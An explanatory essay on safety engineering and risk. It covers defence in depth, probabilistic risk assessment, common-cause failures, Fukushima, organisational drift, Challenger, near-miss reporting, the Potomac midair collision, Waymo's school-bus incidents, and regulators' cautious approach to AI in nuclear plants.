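Defence in depth means successive independent layers of protection, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. Engineers introduced the idea to nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, a paper from the French electricity company EDF. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international safety standards, divides it into five levels:

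| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Strong pipes, careful welding, trained operators |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | A control system that lowers the power when a pump slows down |
| 3 | Keep an accident from damaging the core | Emergency pumps that replace water after a pipe breaks |
| 4 | Limit the consequences if the core is damaged | A strong building around the reactor, with filtered vents |
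| 5 | Protect people from radioactive material that escapes | Evacuation, shelter, bans on local food |

At Three Mile Island, the first three levels failed and the fourth largely held. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the scheme covers organisation and behaviour as well as equipment, and it applies to reactors both when they are shut down and when they are at full power.

Analysts can look for gaps in a plant's defences using the method in IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). For each level of defence, they list what could threaten a safety function, such as cooling the fuel, and how each threat could arise. They then check whether the plant has a measure against it. However, measures at every level give little protection if one event can defeat several of them.

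### Redundancy, diversity and separation

Redundancy means having more units than the job requires, such as two pumps where one is enough. It protects mainly against random breakdowns. Diversity means doing the same job in different ways, for example with one electric pump and one that runs on steam, so that a design mistake or a power cut is less likely to stop both. Physical separation means putting the units in different places, so that a single fire or flood is less likely to disable them all.

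A nuclear plant usually needs redundancy, diversity and physical separation in its safety equipment. Identical pumps in separate buildings can share a manufacturing defect, and a single flood can disable two very different pumps in the same basement.

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The plant had plenty of backup equipment, but many of the cables for that equipment ran close together. The fire disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, and the operators had to improvise with other pumps to prevent damage to the core. American regulators later required plants to keep the cables of backup systems apart or put fire barriers between them.

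### Calculating how often a core might be damaged

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a plant's protections would all fail. The following example uses invented numbers for a plant that loses its outside electricity.

1. **Choose an initiating event and estimate its frequency.** Suppose the plant loses outside power once in 20 years.
2. Draw an event tree, which branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. Here the safeguards are two diesel generators, a steam-driven pump that needs only batteries, and the return of outside power before the batteries run out.
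3. Draw a fault tree for each safeguard, working backwards from its failure to the causes. Suppose each diesel has a 1% chance of not starting and a 1% chance of stopping too soon, or 2% in all. Both then fail independently 4 times in 10,000. Shared causes, such as contaminated fuel, add another 6 in 10,000, so the plant has no diesel power in 1 of every 1,000 power losses.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each branch and add up the branches that end with a damaged core.

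If the steam pump fails 1 time in 20 and outside power returns too late 1 time in 10, the event tree has four branches:

| Diesels | Steam pump | Outside power returns in time | Core | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | About 1 in 20 |
| Both fail | Works | Yes | Safe | 1 in 23,000 |
| Both fail | Works | No | Damaged | 1 in 210,000 |
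| Both fail | Fails | Too late to help | Damaged | 1 in 400,000 |

The last two branches add up to about one damaged core in 140,000 years. Analysts repeat the calculation for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and other initiating events, then add the results to get the plant's core damage frequency. They also estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm.

Such frequencies also help engineers decide what to improve. In the example, larger batteries that halved the chance of power returning too late would reduce the total by a third, which is more than a perfect steam pump would.

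The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first large assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study, which examined two American reactors and estimated that each would have one core melt per 20,000 years of operation. The study found that small leaks, equipment faults and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which engineers had concentrated on.

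A review panel reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later involved such a small leak and human error, after which the industry began to take the method more seriously.

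Today, regulators commonly compare the calculated risk with a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years for existing plants and one per 100,000 for new ones. Designers of some new reactors calculate less than one per million. Risk assessments are also becoming more important in licensing. In March 2026 the US NRC finalised a rule that lets designers use them to determine a new reactor's safety requirements, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). An error in the analysis could then lead to the wrong requirements.

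### Why more identical pumps hardly help

The result of a fault tree is often most sensitive to the share of failures with a common cause. Suppose a plant has two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops every pump of that type, both pumps fail together about once in 20,000 demands, instead of once in a million if the failures were independent.

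More generally, let p be the chance that one pump fails, b the share of its failures with a common cause, and n the number of pumps. The chance that all of them fail is about bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ. Additional pumps reduce only the second term, which is already tiny with two:

| Identical pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
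| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 20,000 |

The fourth pump would make the system hardly any safer, and it would be another pump to maintain. An analyst who assumed that the pumps fail independently would think it had made the system a thousand times safer.

Replacing the second pump with a different type is much more effective. If the two types share only 0.5% of their failures, both pumps fail about once in 167,000 demands, less than an eighth as often as two identical pumps.

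This simple model assumes that a shared cause always stops every pump, which is too pessimistic for, say, a maintenance error that affects two pumps out of four. Estimating b is a larger problem. Engineers often use values between 1% and 10%, based on records of past failures, but the worst shared causes may be too rare to appear in those records.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's north-east coast. The three operating reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami reached the plant. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, and the water rose to about 15 metres.

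The flood defeated several safeguards within minutes:

- It wrecked the pumps on the shore that used seawater to carry heat away.
- It drowned most of the diesels, many of which stood in basements.
- Two air-cooled diesels on higher floors stayed dry, but the water ruined the switchgear that connected them to the reactors.
- It disabled the batteries of reactors 1 and 2, so operators lost most of their instruments and much of their control over valves.

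Debris, damaged roads and the lack of electricity also made it harder to pump in water or vent the buildings. The fifth level was also weakened, because the local emergency centre lost power and communications and had no filters to keep out radioactive dust. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted over the next few days. One air-cooled diesel generator and its switchgear survived at reactor 6, and its electricity saved reactors 5 and 6.

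More than 150,000 people left their homes. Fukushima Prefecture attributes over 2,300 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath, many of them old people and hospital patients. The Japanese government has attributed one death, of a worker with lung cancer, to radiation. An evacuation can therefore itself do great harm, although staying would have exposed people to more radiation.

In the example of the plant that loses outside power, core damage is rare because several unlikely failures have to coincide. But if a flood that disabled the diesels, batteries and switchgear came once in 1,000 years, core damage from the flood alone would be about 140 times as frequent as the earlier total, even though the equipment's ordinary reliability had not changed.

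The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had some warning. In 2002, it raised the tsunami height it planned for from 3.1 metres to 5.7 metres. That year, a government research body announced that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast. TEPCO's engineers applied this forecast to the plant in 2008 and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres. The company asked a professional society to study the question and built no new defences in the meantime. It gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure four days before the disaster.

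TEPCO's managers regarded the 15.7-metre calculation as hypothetical because experts disagreed about the forecast behind it. In March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives whom prosecutors had accused of negligence, but that ruling was about criminal guilt, not whether the plant was well protected. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or put spare batteries on higher ground without being sure the calculation was right, and these measures would have cost far less than a sea wall. The Onagawa plant, further up the coast and closer to the earthquake, faced a tsunami of about 13 metres and avoided a serious accident, largely because its builders had chosen ground almost 15 metres above the sea.

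After the Fukushima disaster, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. New rules in 2013 required stronger protection against tsunamis and made preparations for core damage compulsory. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators where floods and earthquakes are unlikely to destroy them, and the industry set up two depots that can deliver more within 24 hours. This equipment can help even in a disaster nobody predicted, but staff need enough time to connect it.

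Veneau and colleagues conclude that Fukushima confirmed the merits of defence in depth. They work for a company that runs reactors, but their reading is reasonable if defence in depth requires independent layers, which Fukushima lacked. The weakness is that engineers can always say after an accident that the layers were not independent enough. Defence in depth helps prevent accidents only if someone finds what could disable several layers at once beforehand and has the authority to spend money on fixing it.

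### Are the calculated rates too low?

The world's nuclear power plants have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents badly damaged cores in that time: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. They destroyed five cores, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Since the three at Fukushima melted for the same reason, it is better to count accidents when testing a claimed rate:

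| Claimed rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 76% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

If every reactor in history had had an accident rate of one in 100,000, three accidents would be extremely unlikely. A rate of one in 10,000 fits the record well enough.

Critics of this comparison point out that it mixes very different reactors. Chernobyl's design became unstable at low power and lacked the kind of containment building that protected people around Three Mile Island, so its accident is weak evidence about an American or French plant. A historical average also ignores the changes operators made after each accident. Three accidents are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about one accident per 2,300 reactor-years to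 one per 32,000.

But the record could also make reactors look safer than they are. The count leaves out smaller accidents, such as the partial fuel melts at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Many assessments covered only faults that began inside the plant, so their totals excluded tsunamis. Calculated frequencies also omit whatever the analysts did not think of, and usually sabotage.

The comparison is therefore a good reason to distrust very low figures, though it doesn't prove that a particular plant's figure is wrong. By the zero-accident formula, even showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 75 years for a fleet of 400 unchanging reactors. The NRC gets evidence sooner by analysing near misses. Its analysts take an event such as a diesel generator failing during a power cut and calculate how likely core damage was from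 that point.

### Limits that force a shutdown

A risk assessment assumes that the plant has its safety equipment, so a reactor's licence limits how long the reactor may run without that equipment. American operators call these rules limiting conditions for operation. They resemble an airline's minimum equipment list, but they apply while the reactor is running.

Many American reactors with two emergency diesel generators have had 72 hours to repair one that breaks. If the staff miss the deadline, they typically have to stop the nuclear reaction within six hours and cool the reactor down within 36. If both generators are unavailable, they may have only two hours to restore one. The staff must also test equipment regularly to find hidden faults.

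In the example plant, losing one diesel raises the chance of having no diesel power from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 50. Three days in this state add about a sixth of a normal year's risk from power cuts, and a month would add 1.7 years' worth.

The limits are valuable because people agree on them before anyone is under pressure. A large reactor can sell about a million dollars' worth of electricity a day, so a manager who had to decide during a breakdown would have a strong reason to delay the shutdown by another day. To keep running past a written limit, the manager has to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for an exception. It sometimes grants one, for instance when a shutdown would create more risk than a slightly longer repair.

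However, the limits apply only to conditions that someone has listed. On the morning of the tsunami, Fukushima's operators could have met every requirement for working diesel generators, because the height of the switchgear above the sea was part of the approved design.

### Nuclear regulators on AI

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators write in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, so engineers have no established number to enter for it in a fault tree. The regulators also think testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems.

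The regulators therefore want the rest of the plant to provide safety. For example, an AI system might adjust a valve while a simple conventional device prevents it from closing the valve too far. Engineers can then analyse the conventional device and need not assume that the AI works. The regulators advise using the simplest suitable technology, which may mean not using AI at all. They also warn that AI installed at several reactors could cause a common-cause failure.

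Keeping AI away from safety equipment does not always keep it from adding risk. The regulators describe a system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. If following its advice leads to more turbine faults, the reactor has to shut down more often, and each shutdown puts demands on the safety systems. A risk assessment would treat this as an increase in the frequency of an initiating event.

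*Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written by the British consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), considers whether conventional monitors can detect an AI system's errors. A monitor can easily reject a temperature of minus 400 degrees, but it may miss a plausible wrong value until other equipment is affected. Adelard rates the risk as high when an undetectable error could significantly affect a safety function, and recommends starting with systems that have at most limited control.

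Some researchers want to estimate the missing probabilities. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes testing a fixed neural network over separate ranges of input and including the failure rate for each range in a risk assessment. This could work for a narrow task such as reading one temperature sensor. But Adelard points out that failures on inputs unlike the training data are especially hard to quantify, and an accident is likely to produce such inputs. Valiaveedu also recommends conventional backup systems that take over when the risk rises, so his proposal does not rely on the estimates alone.

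Regulators have mostly tried to fit AI into existing rules. In 2024, NRC staff reviewed their regulations and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient, though some areas may need clarification. Detailed technical standards are scarcer. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes an NRC official as saying there was "not a huge amount" of agreed standards. The NRC now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026, but its *Super Intelligence* (2026) says the term refers to the same technologies.

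Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, spent seven months with companies and other regulators examining two proposed uses of AI to interpret images. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, but this was not formal approval, and each system's safety would depend on its detailed design. Few nuclear installations use AI in operation so far, particularly for safety-related functions. The ONR also cites research that found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but did find many possible uses for AI combined with conventional technology.

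Adelard expects regulators to accept the first AI systems for less critical safety uses within about one to five years. It expects AI to reach control rooms in a later phase, three to ten years away, and says the timing depends on research and industry demand.

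## Why can risk grow during years of safe operation?

Licence limits, maintenance intervals and checklists protect people only while staff keep to them. A well-protected system has several safeguards, so it can run for years without an accident even after people stop maintaining one or two of them. During those years, people become more confident because they see no accidents.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

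The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), pictured people at work as moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third may lead to an accident. Managers avoid bankruptcy by asking for more output at lower cost, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures push working practice towards the third boundary, which people usually can't see until they have crossed it.

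Risk can grow without anyone behaving recklessly. People constantly adjust their methods because no rulebook covers every situation, and they keep the adjustments that save effort. Rasmussen points out that civil servants can go on strike simply by following all their rules. Because people routinely depart from the rules, investigators can nearly always find someone who broke one before an accident.

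Defence in depth can hide the drift. If a plant has three safeguards and someone skips one, nothing visible happens. Whether skipping it is safe depends on what other people, who may work in a different department or company, are doing about the other two. Rasmussen therefore expected defence in depth to decay steadily wherever the pressure to save money dominates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant's staff make a dangerous mistake ten times a year. Three independent checks each miss 1% of mistakes.

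| Checks that staff still do | Mistakes that reach the last check | Accidents | Chance of five years without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 1,000 years | 99.5% |
| 1 | 10 a year | 1 in 10 years | 61% |

A manager who drops two of the checks makes accidents 10,000 times as frequent. But the plant will probably still go five years without one, and skipping the checks saves time every day. The second column gives a much earlier warning, because with one check left, somebody catches a mistake that nothing else would have stopped every five weeks or so.

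Rasmussen's main example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. It had left the harbour with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have closed them was asleep. Long before that, the company had moved the ship to Zeebrugge from a route with a different berth, so the crew had to change how they docked. Managers were pressing for quick departures, and extra equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made such ships less stable. Each of these decisions made sense to the people who made it. Rasmussen thought that in such conditions, preventing one slip only delays the accident until another slip triggers it.

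He doubted that wider safety margins would help much, since people tend to use them up. Safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it. On the ferry, a light on the bridge could have shown the captain whether the doors were shut. Captains at the company had asked for one before the accident, but managers had dismissed the idea.

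A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift Rasmussen described. This shows that his assumptions are enough to produce drift, but not that real organisations behave this way. The model also doesn't show how fast drift happens, so managers cannot use it to work out how close they are to the boundary. Drift is evidently not inevitable. Airlines have competed fiercely on cost for decades while the risk to their passengers fell by a factor of about 39, so something must have counteracted the drift.

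### Challenger

Rasmussen explains why practice moves towards a limit, but people can also move the limit itself, as the American sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed.

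The design of the space shuttle's booster joints did not allow hot gas to damage the O-rings. When gas eroded a ring on the second flight, in 1981, engineers' tests suggested that a ring could still seal with much deeper damage, and there was a second ring behind it, so they accepted the erosion. As more rings came back damaged, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted. When it was worse, they analysed it and widened the range they would accept. By 1985 they expected some erosion. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

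The safe returns were weaker evidence for the decision to accept the damage than they seemed. Seven of the 24 earlier flights had come back with signs of damage at the rings. Even if each of those seven flights had carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would have been a 48% chance that all of them returned safely.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at the rockets' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying because the night would be unusually cold. They could not prove that cold caused the damage, since one of the warmest flights had also had some. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Morton Thiokol's managers then overruled it. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damage, but the presidential commission that later investigated the accident also included the undamaged flights. All three launches below 61°F (16°C) had damaged the rings, compared with four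 of the 21 warmer ones, and Challenger took off at about 36°F.

Vaughan argued that those involved mostly followed their procedures and did not think they were gambling with lives. This is more worrying than bad management, because replacing the managers would not help. However, the damage had not become normal to everyone. Six months before the Challenger accident, one engineer warned in a memo that a failed joint could cost lives. Kroll and colleagues treat Challenger as a failure to combine what different teams knew, which fits the memo better than the idea that everyone had stopped worrying.

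NASA did not retain the lesson. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which they had pictures. NASA had come to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem.

### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to resist such decay. They used the term "high-reliability organisations" for those that run hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than its complexity would suggest. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualified if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not.

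The researchers watched people at work on American aircraft carriers, in the FAA's air traffic control system and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. On a carrier, a young crew lands aircraft about a minute apart on a short, moving deck, and so many people leave each year that training never stops. Rank matters less during flight operations, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In one well-known case, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft until the crew found the tool, and they commended the sailor the next day.

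When an air traffic controller was busy, colleagues stood behind him without being asked and watched for conflicts he might miss. Staff at Diablo Canyon had detailed procedures for almost everything but kept revising them because they assumed the procedures were incomplete.

Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew five practices from this research in 1999, which Dietterich summarises:

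- People study every failure and near miss, and take a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- They distrust simple explanations and bring in colleagues with different training to argue about them.
- A small group always keeps track of what the system is doing at that moment.
- Teams practise improvising, so that they can deal with surprises.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem.

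The habit of distrusting quiet periods directly addresses the problem Rasmussen described. It is harder to say how much any of these practices reduces accidents, because the researchers studied organisations with good records without comparing them with similar organisations that had bad records. The practices could be typical of any well-funded organisation. Also, a carrier in peacetime can stop flying while the crew looks for a tool, but it might not do so in a battle.

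### The dispute with Perrow and Sagan

This research seemed to contradict Perrow, who thought that no organisation could reliably manage a complex, tightly coupled system. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose to study the American nuclear arsenal because it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, which seemed to support the Berkeley researchers' view.

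Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. The alarm was a safety device, so the incident supported Perrow's claim that added safeguards can cause accidents. Sagan also found that military organisations learned poorly from such events because they kept the events secret, blamed junior staff or presented the near miss as proof that the system worked.

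La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed such organisations could not fail, only that some managed hazards much better than theory predicted. This is fair, but it makes their position nearly as hard to refute as Perrow's. The same near miss can count as evidence of danger, because it nearly ended badly, or of good management, because someone prevented an accident.

Leveson criticises both Perrow and the Berkeley researchers for treating safety as if it were reliability. She objects that Perrow focuses on backups and the Berkeley researchers on whether people perform their tasks consistently, though consistency does not help if the task itself is wrong. She also doubts that leaving decisions to people on the spot is always safe. A sailor who stops a landing needs to know only that something is on the deck. But at Three Mile Island, the operators' decision to switch off the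 shaking pumps was also sensible locally, and it helped to destroy the core. Front-line staff therefore need the power to stop an operation more than the power to change it, at least where stopping is safe.

### How aviation and nuclear power learn from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

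This led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe incidents to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA, which pays for the system, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. Many airlines have similar programmes, in which a committee from the company, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews each report.

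Protection gets people to report mistakes that nobody else saw. But the number of reports does not measure the number of incidents. Reports could double because the airspace has become more dangerous or because pilots have become more willing to report.

Independent investigators add an outside view. The NTSB, for example, is separate from the FAA, so it can blame the FAA for an accident. But Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB's recommendations are not binding, and that the road safety regulator, NHTSA, has given unsatisfactory answers to several on automated vehicles.

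Nuclear companies inspect each other. After Three Mile Island, where the warning from Davis-Besse had not reached the operators, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It circulates reports of incidents and sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to spend about two weeks watching how a plant works. Plants with poor ratings pay more for insurance. A worldwide association was founded after Chernobyl. The companies keep the ratings confidential, which makes staff more open with the visitors but prevents the public from checking the ratings.

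Peer review can also miss drift. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining roughly a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. Rust had been clogging an air monitor's filters for years, and staff had been changing them every day or two instead of every month. Neither visiting peers nor government inspectors had recognised the rust as a sign that the lid was corroding.

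### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided over the Potomac River. All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter was on Route 4, which the FAA had placed along the east bank of the river, beneath the approach to one of the runways. Helicopters had to stay at or below 200 feet there. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would have passed about 75 feet below a landing airliner, and that the gap would have been smaller if the helicopter flew further out over the water. Controllers relied heavily on helicopter pilots to see and avoid the airliners.

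Several organisations already had records of close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport:

| Record | Period | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
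| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

In April 2024, a pilot reported to NASA that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below his aircraft as he came in to land. Controllers had not mentioned the helicopter. He suggested keeping helicopters further from landing traffic.

Nobody acted partly because nobody had put the records together. The FAA's radar systems could measure the distance between aircraft, but its staff did not routinely compile the measurements. There was also no standard definition of a close encounter, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026).

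The measure that people did follow was misleading. Airliners carry a device that orders the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It gives no such orders below about 900 feet, where a false one could be dangerous, so a count of these orders could not reveal conflicts just before landing. The airport had 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, so by this measure it looked safer than average. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, required its pilots to report these orders but not the milder warnings that the device still gave at lower heights.

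The Army knew even less because it did not monitor how its helicopters flew. Its programme for doing so had no funding. In the 13 months up to the accident, 260 of 523 flights through the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at least once, according to FAA data. The limit had stopped working, but the Army's safety records for the area were empty.

In many of the 15,214 encounters, the pilots probably had each other in sight, so not all of them should count as ignored warnings. The 85 pilot reports were also mixed in with more than 16,000 from the same airport on other subjects. But some people had recognised the danger in advance. A helicopter working group had proposed changes to Route 4, and the FAA did not adopt them. Price also reports that air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. Better data alone would not have been enough, because the FAA did not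 act on the warnings it already had.

The probable causes named by the NTSB included the placement of the route, the FAA's failure to review it or act on recommendations, and a reliance on visual separation that kept traffic moving efficiently. This comes close to Rasmussen's description of drift. It also raises a problem for the research on high-reliability organisations, which used FAA air traffic control as one of its three models. The case suggests that an organisation can lose the habits those researchers described while its record still looks good, though evidence from one tower four decades later does not refute what they saw.

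The FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts six weeks after the collision. The recommendations in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* include an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of these encounters.

### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops for children to get on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers must wait. Starting in 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past these stopped buses. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents were near misses at worst, and a company that learns well from near misses should have been able to stop them from recurring.

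Waymo traced the problem to software it began releasing in August 2025. It had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. The new software changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and it sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, dates the first known case to 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round the front of a bus and close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of that case from the media and opened an investigation in October.

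Waymo responded quickly by the standards of most industries. It detected the first case through its own monitoring, found the cause in October, and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. But the August software cannot explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded cases since May.

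On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote that it had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, including five that month after Waymo updated its software. In one, a car passed the bus "while the student was still in the road", according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it solved the problem. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that Waymo refused. The company said its cars had not hit anyone, safely handled thousands of school buses a week, and were better at it than human drivers.

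After a twentieth case, the district published its videos on 1 December. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall changed nothing in the cars, because it covered the update they had all received by 17 November.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped as it approached a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

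The software fix could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped and the mistake was the agent's. Waymo had fixed one cause of the hazard, but another brought it back, much as Rasmussen would have expected. Five weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked how remote assistance decides that a car may pass a stopped bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). A simple rule could have covered both causes, such as requiring a car to stay put beside any possible school bus until the bus moves off, whatever the software predicts or the agent answers. The drawback is that some cars would wait behind buses that are merely parked.

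By late January, the Austin district had counted 23 cases and the NTSB had opened its own investigation (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The three new cases since 1 December were an improvement on the autumn's rate of 1.5 a week, which would have produced about eight.

Koopman estimates that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Waymo claims its record is better than theirs. Settling the question would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had met, which NHTSA has asked Waymo to disclose. Koopman also points out that Waymo could have acted without halting service completely, for example by putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding places where buses stop. Waymo's low overall crash rate does not show that its cars are safe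 around school buses or in construction zones.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Citations depend on someone recording the car, but Austin's school buses have cameras. If violations had continued even at the winter's lower rate, the city would have recorded about ten in the school weeks since March. If the cameras were still running, Waymo had probably solved most of the problem by March, about four months after it first said it had.

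## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

When the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads around school hours, Waymo refused, saying its cars handled school buses better than human drivers. Better data could have narrowed this disagreement but not ended it, because somebody would still have to choose how much risk schoolchildren should face. Regulators have four main tests for such choices. They can set a fixed limit, require companies to reduce the risk as far as is reasonable, compare a new system with what people already do, or weigh its risks against its benefits.

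### Fixed limits and reasonable cost

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses fixed limits for the highest risks and a test of reasonable cost below them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these guideline figures for one person's risk of death per year:

| Risk of death per year | HSE's view |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions |
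| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The stricter limit protects people who did not choose the risk, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant.

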